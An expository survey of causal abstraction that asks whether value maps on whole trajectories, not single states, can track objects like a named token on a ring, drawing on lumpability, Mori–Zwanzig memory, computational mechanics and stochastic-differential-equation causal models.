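# Causal abstraction defined on whole trajectories instead of fixed variables

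## What is a causal abstraction, and what does it assume about variables?

A causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, a detailed *fine* model and a simpler *coarse* model, in which both predict the same effects when someone interferes with the system. The literature usually calls these models low-level and high-level. For example, a physicist can describe the air in a room by the motion of every molecule or by its temperature and pressure, and heating the room changes both descriptions. The temperature model is a causal abstraction of the molecular one if working out the new temperature directly always gives the same result as working out the new motion of every molecule and then averaging.

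*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) describes several groups who want such a relation. Some scientists have hypotheses at one level of detail and data at another. Interpretability researchers know every weight in a neural network and want a readable algorithm that matches what the network does. Others want AI systems to find causal variables in raw data on their own. The paper also reports that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus about which of several related definitions fits which situation. Much of this work goes back to a 2017 definition, which depends on a few formal concepts.

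### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of some variables, an equation for each variable giving its value in terms of the others, and some outside noise standing for everything the model leaves out. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use a room with two light bulbs and a window:

$$B_1 = E_1,\qquad B_2 = E_2,\qquad L = B_1 \text{ or } B_2 \text{ or } E_3.$$

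$B_1$ and $B_2$ indicate whether each bulb is on, and $L$ indicates whether there is light in the room. The noise terms $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ represent who touched the switches and whether the sun is out, and are modeled as independent fair coin flips. The room is dark only if all three flips come up 0, so there is light with probability 7/8.

An intervention replaces an equation. Removing the first bulb, written $do(B_1=0)$, means replacing $B_1=E_1$ with $B_1=0$ and leaving everything else alone. The chance of light falls to 3/4, and to 1/2 if the second bulb is also removed. Observing that the room is dark lets us infer that both bulbs are off, but if we *force* $L$ to 0, it no longer depends on its causes, and each bulb is still on with probability 1/2.

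Rubenstein and colleagues add a list of allowed interventions to the model. In the light-bulb case it has four entries: do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, remove both. The list has a natural order. One intervention comes below another if the second does everything the first does and possibly more, so removing the first bulb comes below removing both, while removing the first and removing the second are not comparable. The list of variables, their possible values and the allowed interventions together make up the model's *signature*. (Some authors use the word for the variables and values alone.)

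### Exact transformation

Take a fine model with states $\mathcal X$ and allowed interventions $\mathcal I_X$, and a coarse model with states $\mathcal Y$ and allowed interventions $\mathcal I_Y$. Two maps connect them. The value map $\tau:\mathcal X\to\mathcal Y$ turns each fine state into a coarse one, and the intervention map $\omega:\mathcal I_X\to\mathcal I_Y$ gives the coarse intervention that each fine intervention amounts to. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if $\omega$ is onto, preserves the order of interventions, and satisfies

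$$\tau\big(P_X^{do(i)}\big)=P_Y^{do(\omega(i))}\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ in } \mathcal I_X.$$

To get the left side, we carry out intervention $i$ on the fine model, which gives a probability distribution over fine states, and then summarise each state with $\tau$. To get the right side, we translate the intervention first and then carry it out on the coarse model. The equation, usually called consistency, requires the two resulting distributions to be the same.

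$\omega$ must be onto because otherwise the coarse model could contain interventions that correspond to nothing anyone can do to the fine system, and its predictions about them would not apply to that system.

Rubenstein and colleagues give two small examples that show why the order condition is needed. In both, the coarse model keeps only the sum $X_1+X_2$ and a variable that depends on it. In the first, the noise makes $X_2=-X_1$, so the sum is always 0 without any intervention, just as it would be in a coarse model where an intervention holds it at 0. Fixing $X_2$ at 0 lets the sum vary, as it would in a coarse model with no intervention. An $\omega$ that pairs the two models' interventions this way satisfies the consistency equation, but it maps the detailed model without an intervention to the coarse model with one.

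Requiring that "do nothing" translate to "do nothing" would rule out the first case but not the second. Let $X_1$ equal 1. Fixing $X_2$ at 0 then amounts to setting the sum to 1, and fixing both at 0 amounts to setting the sum to 0. The second intervention adds a step to the first in the fine model but contradicts it in the coarse model. Preserving the order rules out both cases, and it lets someone who has already intervened reason about further interventions using only the coarse model.

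### The cholesterol case

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and experiments that changed it through diet gave contradictory results. The total is a sum of two things, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, put invented numbers on the problem:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
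|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In people with low HDL and low LDL, diet A raises HDL and diet B raises LDL. Both diets move total cholesterol from Low to Medium, but diet A cuts the risk from 0.4 to 0.1, while diet B doubles it to 0.8.

In a coarse model with only two variables, the total and heart disease, both diets would have to correspond to the same intervention, setting the total to Medium. Diet A puts everyone at a Medium total, but doing nothing would leave only 44% of the invented population there, since 20% have high HDL and 40%, independently, have high LDL. Any intervention that sets heart disease directly is also ruled out, because it would make the disease certain or impossible. The same reasoning applies to diet B. A single coarse intervention would therefore have to produce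 both a risk of 0.1 and a risk of 0.8, which is impossible under any choice of equations or noise.

Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, and they point out that a randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. Researchers who ran a trial of diet A would conclude that 0.1 is *the* effect of a Medium total. Observing the population would not help either, because on these numbers about 61% of people with a Medium total have heart disease, and neither diet produces that rate.

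Total cholesterol would work as a cause of heart disease if the two middle rows of the table had the same risk. It might still fail as a cause of something else. Spirtes and Scheines include a second disease that depends on HDL alone, so its risk would depend on the mix of HDL and LDL behind a Medium total. Whether a coarse variable is legitimate therefore depends on which other variables the coarse model contains. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a related general result for many fine causes that feed linearly into many fine effects. The average cause and the average effect form an exact transformation if each cause contributes the same total amount across all the effects, and if the allowed interventions set all the causes together or all the effects together. HDL and LDL push in opposite directions, so they don't meet the equal-contribution condition.

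### Tighter definitions

Exact transformation excludes the bad cholesterol model, but it allows some very strange ones. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with two unrelated models. The only intervention allowed on either is to do nothing, and the noise in each takes one value with certainty, so each model has one possible outcome. Mapping every state of the first model to the outcome of the second satisfies consistency, and so does the same kind of map in reverse, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds a subtler example in which the value map can shuffle equally probable values without breaking consistency, even though the shuffled version has no causal meaning.

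Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of stricter definitions. A *uniform transformation* must work for every distribution of the fine model's noise, with a suitable coarse distribution for each, so it can't qualify only because of a particular choice of probabilities.

That still lets the modeller choose $\tau$ and $\omega$ separately, so the two may not match. Suppose $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, and the two are independent in another. The first model allows only interventions on $X_1$, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. With $\tau$ as the identity, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, because $\omega$ may translate "set $X_1$ to 0" as "set both to 0". A *τ-abstraction* removes this freedom by computing $\omega$ from $\tau$. A fine intervention translates to a coarse intervention if $\tau$ maps the set of states compatible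 with the fine intervention exactly onto the set compatible with the coarse one. Otherwise, the fine intervention has no translation. The map $\tau$ must also be onto, so that every coarse state has a fine counterpart.

A *strong abstraction* also requires that every possible coarse intervention be the translation of some fine one, and that consistency hold for every fine intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern give an example that fails the consistency requirement, in which an object with a velocity, a height and a mass is summarised by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass is compatible with every combination of the two energies, because the velocity and height can vary, so the rule above translates it as "do nothing". But changing the mass of an object at a given height and speed changes its energies. The summary is still a usable τ-abstraction if the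 modeller allows only interventions that set all three quantities at once.

The strictest definition is *constructive abstraction*. It divides the fine variables into separate blocks, one for each coarse variable and one for the variables that the coarse model ignores. Each coarse variable is a function of its own block. In Beckers and Halpern's voting example, the fine model has 99 voters, two advertisements and a vote count, and the coarse model replaces the voters with the totals of three groups of 33. Setting every vote in a group corresponds to setting that group's total, but setting only voter 3's vote doesn't correspond to any coarse intervention, because the total still depends on the other 32 votes.

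Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most common version in practice, and recent work supports this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adopts it because exactness alone does not show which part of the fine model each coarse variable corresponds to. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show that the map behind any constructive abstraction can be broken into three steps: dropping the leftover variables, merging each block into one variable, and then merging values that the coarse model does not distinguish. Approximate versions measure how much the results of the two routes differ.

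Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from technicalities. Wentworth's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* gives a counterexample that seems right, though it lacks a full proof. The fine model computes a row of quantities but stores them in scrambled order, and one further variable records the scrambling. The coarse model lists the same quantities unscrambled. The value map uses the scrambling variable to restore the order, so every coarse variable depends on that one fine variable, which can't belong to all the blocks at once. Which part of the fine model carries a given coarse quantity depends on the scrambling.

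### What the definitions fix in advance

In Wentworth's example a single fine state still contains everything that the value map needs. What if it doesn't?

All the definitions above start from two fixed signatures. The modeller lists the fine variables and the coarse variables before anything happens, and Geiger and colleagues include "a fixed set of variables" in their definition of a causal model. This makes it awkward to represent objects that appear or vanish partway through. The possible values of each variable and the allowed interventions are fixed too. Exactness depends heavily on which interventions are allowed, and Rubenstein and colleagues note that their own examples would stop being exact if they allowed more. The definitions also use one value map for all circumstances. In *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro (2022) found that every proposal up to then used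 a function covering all outcomes of the fine model, and that authors usually took for granted that it was deterministic.

For an ordinary value map on states, this last assumption is a problem even for very simple objects. Suppose two identical cups sit on a round table with places 1, 2 and 3, and the fine model records only which places are occupied. Ana's cup starts at place 1 and the other at place 2. The cups move one at a time. The other cup moves from 2 to 3, Ana's moves from 1 to 2, and then the other moves from 3 to 1. The occupied places go from {1, 2} to {1, 3} to {2, 3} and back to {1, 2}, and Ana's cup ends at place 2. If nobody had touched the cups, the final state would also be {1, 2}, but Ana's cup would be at place 1. No function of the final state can give the location of Ana's cup in both cases, but a function of the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of states over time,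 can.

The definition of exact transformation allows this. A model can have a separate variable for each quantity at each moment, so that one state of the model is a whole trajectory. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a theorem in which the fine model is a linear process that converges over time and $\tau$ sends each trajectory to its limit. The allowed interventions hold a quantity constant for all time, and the coarse model does not include time. Geiger and colleagues treat a sorting algorithm similarly, merging variables until each one holds the full history of a position in the list and then keeping only the final sorted value. Both maps take in a whole trajectory and keep only where it ends up. Following Ana's cup would require a coarse model that also tracks what happens along the way, runs through time alongside the fine model, and still gives the right answer when somebody moves a cup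 halfway through. Can a value map on whole trajectories do that, and what would it gain over a map on states?

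## When does a coarse description need the past as well as the present?

The trouble with Ana's cup can arise from a single simple rule. In an invented example, two identical tokens, A and B, sit opposite each other on a ring of six sites, numbered 0 to 5 clockwise. The fine state records only which sites are occupied. At each tick, either both tokens rest or both move one site clockwise. A starts at 0 and B at 3, and three clockwise steps give

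$$\{0,3\}\to\{1,4\}\to\{2,5\}\to\{3,0\}.$$

The last state is the same as the first, but the tokens have swapped places. If they had rested for three ticks instead, the state would also be {0, 3}, but A would still be at 0. As with the cups, the final state isn't enough to locate A, but the full sequence of states is, because it shows how many steps the tokens took (unless it is sampled only every third tick).

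The intervention map needs the history too, as the value map does. Deleting the token at site 0 removes A if the tokens rested and B if they rotated. The fine state and the fine intervention are the same in both cases, but the coarse interventions differ.

Whether this matters depends on what the coarse model is for. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries that can answer a chosen set of queries about a system, and judges it by how far its answers differ from the true ones. In the ring, the present state is enough to answer "How many tokens are there?", but "Where is A?" is a query about the system only if the system's variables include its trajectory.

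In the ring, we need the past to determine the coarse state. Most existing theory covers a different case, in which the fine state determines the coarse state, but the coarse state alone does not predict what comes next.

### Lumpability

A Markov chain is a random process in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state. If we group the states and record only the group, the result is often not a Markov chain. Kemeny and Snell called a chain lumpable if the grouped process is still a Markov chain. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas et al., 2024) distinguishes strong from weak lumpability. Strong lumpability requires the grouped process to be a Markov chain with the same transition chances wherever the original chain starts. This holds if all the states in a group have the same chance of moving to any given other group. Weak lumpability requires only that the grouped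 process be a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution.

One of their examples of strong lumpability is the Ehrenfest model, which describes $n$ gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with probability $q$. If $z$ molecules are in the first chamber, the count falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. These probabilities depend on how many molecules are in the chamber and not on which ones, so the current count determines the probabilities for the next one, whatever the earlier counts were.

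Here is a three-state chain that isn't lumpable:

| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| b | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we group a and b together as G. The system always enters G at a, so after one step in G its chance of leaving is 0.9. If it is still in G after two steps, it must be in b, and its chance of leaving G is 0.1 at each step until it leaves. An observer who knows only that the system is in G can't tell which chance applies.

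In the long run, this chain spends a third of its time in each state. A memoryless coarse model fitted to those frequencies would give a 0.5 chance of leaving G at every step. It would correctly predict that visits to G last two steps on average, but it would be badly wrong about individual visits, because 90% of them last one step and the others last 11 steps on average.

Here the coarse past makes up for the missing detail. If the system was in c one step ago and is in G now, it is in a. If it was in G at both times, it is in b. But the coarse past isn't always enough. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state chain in which states 1 and 3 always lead to state 1 or 2, with equal chances, and states 2 and 4 always lead to 3 or 4, also with equal chances. If states 1 and 2 form one group and states 3 and 4 form another, then from a uniform start the coarse process behaves like a series of fair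 coin flips, so its history doesn't help predict the next group. Someone who sees the fine state can predict the next group with certainty. The grouped process is a Markov chain for this starting distribution, so the original chain is weakly lumpable, but coarse history cannot restore the information lost by grouping.

### The memory term in physics

Physicists face the same problem when they follow a few quantities in a system with many. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which is about sixty years old, gives an exact equation for the quantities they keep. In discrete time, it has the form

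$$g_{n+1}=\Omega_0\,g_n+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Omega_k\,g_{n-k}+W_n.$$

Here $g_n$ lists the coarse quantities at step $n$. The first term gives the effect of their present values, and the sum gives the effect of their past values. The last term, usually called noise, comes from fine details that the coarse quantities do not reveal. It can appear even if the fine system is deterministic.

The past matters because the variables left out of the model, called unresolved variables, carry its effects forward. *Data-Driven Mori-Zwanzig* (2023) describes the memory term as an "echo" in which an earlier coarse value affects the unresolved variables, which later affect the coarse values. For example, a large particle pushes the surrounding fluid aside, and the disturbed fluid pushes back a moment later. A model that tracks only the particle has to treat that push as an effect of the particle's past velocity.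 The memory and the noise also depend on each other, because both come from the same unresolved variables. *Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows* (2025) notes that modelers often overlook this dependence.

Aristoff, Johnson and Perez (2023), in *Arbitrarily accurate, nonparametric coarse graining with Markov renewal processes*, use a version for grouped states. Let $T(n)$ be the table of chances of being in each group $n$ steps after entering a given one. Then

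$$T(n)=\sum_{s=1}^{n}K(s)\,T(n-s),$$

where the tables $K(s)$ are called memory kernels.

In the three-state chain, $K(1)$ is the table of one-step chances. Using $K(1)$ alone, the chance of being in G two steps after entering it would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.91. The true chance is 0.99, because a system that stays in G has moved to b and will probably stay longer. $K(2)$ adds the missing 0.08. The correction in $K(3)$ is 0.064, and each later one is 0.8 times the one before, so the corrections shrink but never reach zero.

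Aristoff and colleagues prove that every kernel after $K(1)$ is zero if the coarse process is a Markov chain. They tested the method on simulations of alanine dipeptide, a small protein, and sorted its shapes into four groups. To reduce the memory needed, they counted a move to a new group only once the molecule had stayed there for a set time. A memoryless model of the groups was considerably less accurate than theirs except over long timescales. A few kernels were enough for their model to match the reference data well.

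The ring doesn't fit the Mori–Zwanzig scheme, which describes how coarse quantities change when those quantities are functions of the fine state. A's position is not a function of the recorded state, so there is no $g_n$ for the equation to describe.

### Causal states

Kernels use the past without saying which parts of it matter. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, address this by putting two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. They call the groups *causal states*. In symbols, histories $h$ and $h'$ belong together if

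$$P(\text{future}\mid h)=P(\text{future}\mid h')$$

for futures of every length.

Suppose an observer of the three-state chain sees only G and c. If the history ends in c, the chain always moves to G next. If it ends in c and then G, the chain has a 0.9 chance of leaving G, but if it ends in two Gs, the chance is 0.1. These three kinds of history are the causal states, and they correspond to c, a and b in that order, so the observer can recover the hidden states from the coarse record.

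Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no summary of the past predicts better than causal states do, and that every other summary that predicts equally well keeps at least as much information. For the chain, the causal state carries about 1.58 bits of information on average and the present group carries about 0.92, so perfect prediction requires about two-thirds of a bit more memory. A predictor doesn't need to store the whole history, because the present causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) still uses the method, applying it to rows of magnetic spins.

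Despite their name, causal states are defined by prediction, not intervention. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that causality enters their theory only in an extremely weak sense, and Rosas and colleagues warn that causal states guarantee correct answers about interventions only if the observer sees the whole system. In the chain, for example, suppose the system is in c and somebody forces it into b. The coarse record now ends in c and then G, so the observer expects the system to leave G with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.1. The observer could infer the fine state from the coarse history only because the system always entered G in the same way. "Put the system in G" is therefore as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol", and knowing the past doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

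Causal states also don't track A. Suppose a fair coin decides at each tick whether the tokens on the ring rest or rotate. The probabilities of future patterns of occupied sites then depend only on the present pattern. Histories that end with A at 0 and histories that end with A at 3 give the same probabilities, so they belong to the same causal state. Grouping them doesn't make predictions worse, because which token is A doesn't affect which sites will be occupied. But a learner trained only to predict the fine states with as little memory as possible would discard the information needed to find A.

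### Maps from histories to coarse states

Can we choose the coarse question first and then keep whatever part of the history answers it? Rosas and colleagues allow this. Their coarse process can be any function of the fine past, $Z_t=g(\ldots,X_{t-1},X_t)$, and they give three ways in which it could be self-sufficient:

- *Informational closure*: the fine past adds nothing to the coarse past for predicting the coarse future.
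- *Causal closure*: grouping fine pasts by the coarse futures they predict gives the same states as grouping coarse pasts in this way.
- *Computational closure*: the causal states of the coarse process are a function of the causal states of the fine process.

They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, even when the coarse process depends on the past. The three-state chain is not lumpable, but it meets this standard because two successive coarse values give as much information as the fine state does. The four-state chain does not meet it.

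For coarse processes that depend only on the present fine state, Rosas and colleagues also prove that informational closure implies computational closure. The review *Emergence* (2025) omits this restriction when it reports the result as showing that informational and causal closure are more restrictive than computational closure. The restriction is needed because the implication can fail when the coarse process depends on the past. Rosas and colleagues also say this, but their example, a copy of the fine process delayed by one step, doesn't establish it. The copy is not informationally closed, because the fine past already contains its next value, which generally can't be predicted from the copy's own past.

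The ring seems to be a working example. A coin decides each move, so A is equally likely to rest or advance, and the complete record of occupied sites predicts A's next position no better than A's own past does. A's position is therefore informationally closed, yet it isn't a function of the fine causal states. The theorems assume a process with no beginning and unchanging statistics, whereas the ring needs a moment when somebody names a token "A", but the same calculation works. So A can have laws of its own even though neither the present fine state nor the best predictive summary of the fine past determines its position.

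Reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn to act from rewards, offers a second way to decide what to keep. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) considers a map $\phi$ from an agent's history of observations, rewards and actions to a small set of states. The usual requirement is that, for each possible action, all histories mapped to the same state give the same probabilities for the next state and reward. This is lumpability applied to histories instead of fine states, with the agent's actions included.

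Hutter shows that an agent can do well without it. One of his maps works out, for each history, the best long-run reward available after each possible action, rounds these values, and merges histories whose rounded values match. The merged process may need memory to predict, but a memoryless model built from it still leads to nearly optimal actions. The number of states also has a bound that doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is:

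$$|\mathcal S|\le\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal A|}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the loss the agent will tolerate, $\gamma$ is the factor by which it discounts each further step into the future, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerated loss of 1 on a scale up to 10, the bound is nine million states. As Hutter points out, anyone who already knew the best values would know how to act without the map. The theorem is useful because a learner searching for a good map doesn't need one that removes all memory.

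On the ring, this map would track A only if some reward depended on A. If the agent is rewarded while A remains, the value of deleting the token at site 0 depends on whether the tokens rested or rotated, so the map keeps those histories separate. The map merges them if the reward depends only on the number of tokens. But Hutter's guarantee covers good actions, not correct predictions, so it is weaker than the consistency that causal abstraction requires.

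### Is a history only a larger state?

One could object that a map on histories is nothing new, because if we define the state to include everything that has happened so far, the map becomes an ordinary map on states. Hutter likewise notes that, in his own setting, treating the whole history as the state formally makes every process memoryless.

This is correct as a claim about what can be expressed, but the full history is usually more than anyone needs. On the ring, it is enough to add one bit that records whether A is at site 0, 1 or 2. The bit flips whenever the occupied sites go from {2, 5} to {0, 3}, and otherwise stays the same. With the bit included, the ring has six states instead of three, and the state determines A's position.

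Physicists routinely make this kind of repair. Bockius, Braun and colleagues simulated an S-shaped particle sliding through a bath of 5,000 smaller ones in *Determining extended Markov parameterizations for vector-valued generalized Langevin Equations* (2025). The particle's velocity has memory because the bath reacts to it with a delay. They replaced the memory with 10 to 20 auxiliary variables and closely reproduced how the particle's velocity correlates with its later velocity. The larger model has no memory term and takes much less computation to simulate.

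But these variables came from fitting the data, and someone must also add the bit on the ring, set it correctly at the start and update it at every tick, because the fine model contains only occupied sites and its rules work without the bit. If an AI system's fine model has no such bit, saying that a larger model *could* have one doesn't give us a map from the model that exists.

Interventions make it harder to keep the bit correct. Suppose someone swaps the two tokens. The same sites are occupied, so the update rule doesn't change the bit, which is now wrong. A map on histories fails in the same way if the history records only which sites are occupied. Both methods need a record of the swap, so the history map has no advantage here.

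The amount of extra state depends on how the objects can move. If $n$ tokens on a ring never pass each other, they keep their order, so there are only $n$ ways to match their names to the occupied sites. If the objects can move around each other, there are $n!$ ways. For 10 objects, that multiplies the number of states by 3,628,800, though storing the right match takes only 22 bits. For 100 objects, it takes 525 bits. Raw histories grow much faster. In *Data-driven abstractions via adaptive refinements and a Kantorovich metric*, Banse, Romao and colleagues (2023) note that the number of possible observation sequences increases exponentially with their length, so they lengthen the sequences only where this improves the coarse model most.

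So a small label usually takes less storage than a recorded history if we know from the start which object we will want to follow, but often we don't. Someone might point to the token now at site 3 and ask where it was ten ticks ago. We can answer that from the recorded history, even if nobody had thought of the question when the tokens began to move, but not from the bit, which only shows whether the token is A.

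## How can a causal model treat whole trajectories as its variables?

We can locate A from a record of the past, but a causal abstraction must also correctly predict the effects of interventions. This requires a causal model in which trajectories have causes and effects. One option is to give each process a single variable whose value is its whole trajectory. The other is to give it a separate variable at every instant, which keeps the values simple but makes the number of variables infinite.

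### One variable for each process

Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues (2016), in *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models*, gave each process a single variable and called the result a dynamic structural causal model. Their main example is a row of masses between two walls, joined by springs and slowed by friction. With two masses, the position of mass 2 obeys

$$m_2\ddot X_2=k_2(L-X_2-l_2)-k_1(X_2-X_1-l_1)-b_2\dot X_2.$$

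The terms on the right are the pull of the spring between mass 2 and the wall at $L$, the pull of the spring between the two masses, and friction. This equation gives the acceleration of mass 2 at each instant. The dynamic model replaces it with $X_2=F_2(X_1)$, where $F_2$ takes the entire motion of mass 1 and returns the entire motion that mass 2 settles into. Similarly, a function $F_1$ takes the motion of mass 2 and returns the motion of mass 1.

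An intervention forces a variable to follow a chosen trajectory for all time. For example, we can make mass 1 swing back and forth by dropping its equation and leaving the equation for mass 2 alone. If mass 1 swings by an amount $A$ around its resting position at frequency $\omega$, mass 2 ends up swinging at the same frequency by

$$\frac{k_1A}{\sqrt{(k_1+k_2-m_2\omega^2)^2+b_2^2\omega^2}}.$$

(The paper prints $b_2m_2\omega^2$ as the last term, but that doesn't follow from the equation of motion.) Suppose both masses and all the spring constants are 1, the friction coefficient is 0.1, and mass 1 swings by one unit. At $\omega=1$, mass 2 swings by about one unit, almost in step with mass 1. At $\omega=2$, it swings by about half a unit in nearly the opposite direction. The effect of mass 2's starting position and speed halves about every 14 time units, so it soon becomes negligible.

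The modeller first chooses a set of trajectories large enough to contain both the interventions and the system's responses to them. The set must be *modular*, meaning that any trajectory allowed for one variable can be combined with any trajectory allowed for another. The set of all constant trajectories is modular and gives an ordinary model of resting positions. If the springs are identical, for example, each mass rests halfway between its neighbours.

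Single waves also form a modular set, but the set doesn't contain all the responses. If we force the two neighbours of a mass to swing at different frequencies, the mass follows a mixture of both. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore allow sums of waves.

They also require *dynamic stability*, meaning that the system converges to the same trajectory in the set from any initial conditions. If the system is stable whenever all the variables but one are forced, the modeller can work out each function $F_i$ by forcing every variable except $X_i$. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the resulting model also predicts the effects of interventions on any smaller group of variables, as long as the system remains dynamically stable under them. They also prove that intervening on the differential equations and then deriving the dynamic model gives the same result as deriving the model first and then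 intervening on it. This result has the same form as consistency, but it covers only permanent interventions and long-run behaviour.

To follow an object, we need its later position to depend on where it started, and dynamic stability rules out that dependence. Ana's cup is hers because of where it was at the start. If it had started at place 2 and the other cup at place 1, with the same places occupied from then on, her cup would be somewhere else no matter how long we waited. A model that includes the position of her cup is therefore not dynamically stable, and this method can't produce it. Where the method does work, neither a thing's origin nor a brief disturbance has any effect in the long run.

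Researchers often want to know when an effect happens and whether it lasts. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) describes work by Ecker and colleagues on the effect of living in a city rather than the countryside in early adulthood. They define the effect as a curve, $\theta(t)=E[y_1(t)-y_0(t)]$, which gives the expected difference between the two outcomes at each time $t$. To predict this curve, a model must keep the part of the trajectory that the long-run version discards.

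### Keeping the start, the noise and the order of time

Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, cover the whole period from the start to a fixed end time $T$. A stochastic differential equation describes how a quantity changes from moment to moment when random pushes act on it. Their running example is the repressilator, a loop of three genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Each gene makes a protein that suppresses the next gene: lacI suppresses tetR, tetR suppresses cI, and cI suppresses lacI. tetR also suppresses a fourth gene, GFP, which doesn't affect the others. For each gene $i$ and the gene $j$ that suppresses it,

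$$dM_i=\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1+|P_j|^n}+\alpha_0-M_i\Big)dt+\sigma\,dZ^M_i,\qquad dP_i=\beta(M_i-P_i)\,dt+\sigma\,dZ^P_i.$$

$M_i$ is the amount of messenger RNA, from which the cell makes the protein, and $P_i$ is the amount of the protein. The $dZ$ terms are the random pushes. A higher level of protein $j$ slows the production of $M_i$, and $P_i$ follows $M_i$ with a delay, so the levels of the three proteins rise and fall in turn. Knocking out lacI means setting its messenger RNA to 0 at all times. In a simulated run, tetR then rises to a high level because nothing suppresses it, and cI falls.

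Each mechanism takes whole trajectories as input and returns a whole trajectory. Mechanisms here must be *adapted*, meaning that the output up to any time depends only on the input up to that time. In symbols, $f(t,x)=f(t,x^{\wedge t})$, where $x^{\wedge t}$ follows the trajectory $x$ until time $t$ and then stays at its value there. The 2016 definition did not require this. An adapted mechanism can depend on the input's entire past, so the framework allows memory. It also allows sudden jumps and feedback loops.

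In a simplified, linear version of the repressilator, we can write the mechanism for messenger RNA explicitly:

$$M_i(t)=M_i(0)e^{-t}+\int_0^t e^{-(t-s)}\big(\gamma-\lambda P_j(s)\big)\,ds+\text{noise}.$$

The first term is what remains of the starting amount. The integral adds up the influence of the suppressing protein over the whole past, weighting recent values most heavily. We find the effect of an intervention on $P_j$ by inserting the chosen trajectory into the integral.

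In this example the influence of the start fades, but the framework doesn't require this. A model of this kind could have one variable for the position of Ana's cup and another for where the cup started.

The equations in a feedback loop can have several solutions or none. Boeken and Mooij therefore require a group of variables to have exactly one adapted solution, apart from events of probability zero, for any adapted trajectories fed into it from outside. They prove that this holds if small changes in the trajectories cause proportionally small changes in the rates, and the rates don't grow too fast. The repressilator meets both conditions.

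They also warn that some interventions make sense mathematically but not in the world. For example, fixing both the inflow and the outflow of atoms in a cell may violate the conservation of atoms. Similarly, for tokens on a ring, an intervention that empties one site without filling another removes a token, even if the modeller didn't intend that.

### What carries over from ordinary causal models

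*Marginalisation* removes variables from a model and keeps the causal predictions about the rest. To remove messenger RNA from the linear repressilator, we substitute the formula above for $M_i$ in the equation for the protein. Each protein then depends directly on the past of the protein that suppresses it. Unlike the original, the smaller model has memory, for the same reason that a particle's motion has memory when we leave out the surrounding fluid. Boeken and Mooij prove that the smaller model gives the same probabilities for the remaining trajectories, with or without interventions on them. They also prove that the order in which we intervene and marginalise doesn't matter.

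This is already a causal abstraction between models of trajectories, but a very limited one, because its value map only drops some of the processes. If the fine model records only which places are occupied, it has no process for Ana's cup, and dropping processes can't create one.

The *do-calculus* is a set of three rules for answering questions about interventions from observations. Under suitable conditions, the rules let us ignore an observation, treat an intervention as an observation, or ignore an intervention. We can check most of these conditions on a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. Boeken and Mooij prove all three rules for whole trajectories, using a graphical test called σ-separation that works even when the graph has loops. The two rules about interventions also need a technical condition on the probabilities, which ensures we never rely on an observation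 that the intervention would make impossible.

So if no chain of arrows leads from one process to another, forcing the first along any trajectory doesn't change the probabilities for the second. In the repressilator, for example, we could force GFP along any trajectory without affecting the other three genes. The graph also implies that once we know the whole trajectory of the tetR protein, knowing the trajectory of lacI doesn't help us predict GFP any better.

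### Cutting a trajectory into pieces

All the interventions so far fix a trajectory from beginning to end. But people usually intervene partway through, for example by moving a cup. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives each intervention a starting time. The original equations hold before that time and the modified ones from then on, so researchers can measure the size of the effect at each moment.

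Boeken and Mooij get a similar result by *time-splitting*. They cut the period from 0 to $T$ into intervals and give each process one variable per interval, whose value is the piece of trajectory in that interval. To knock out lacI for the first half of a run, they set its messenger RNA to 0 at the start and throughout the first interval. When the intervention ends, the system returns to its usual oscillation. Because the mechanisms are adapted, no arrow in the new graph points from a later interval to an earlier one. Joining the pieces gives back the original trajectories, so splitting them loses no information.

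The split graph can also show what we need to measure. Suppose we want to know how forcing GFP along some trajectory early in the run would change its final level, but we have only observations. The level of tetR affects GFP both early and late, so GFP's early trajectory and final level would be correlated even if one had no effect on the other. According to the do-calculus, adjusting for tetR's starting level and its trajectory over the same early period is enough.

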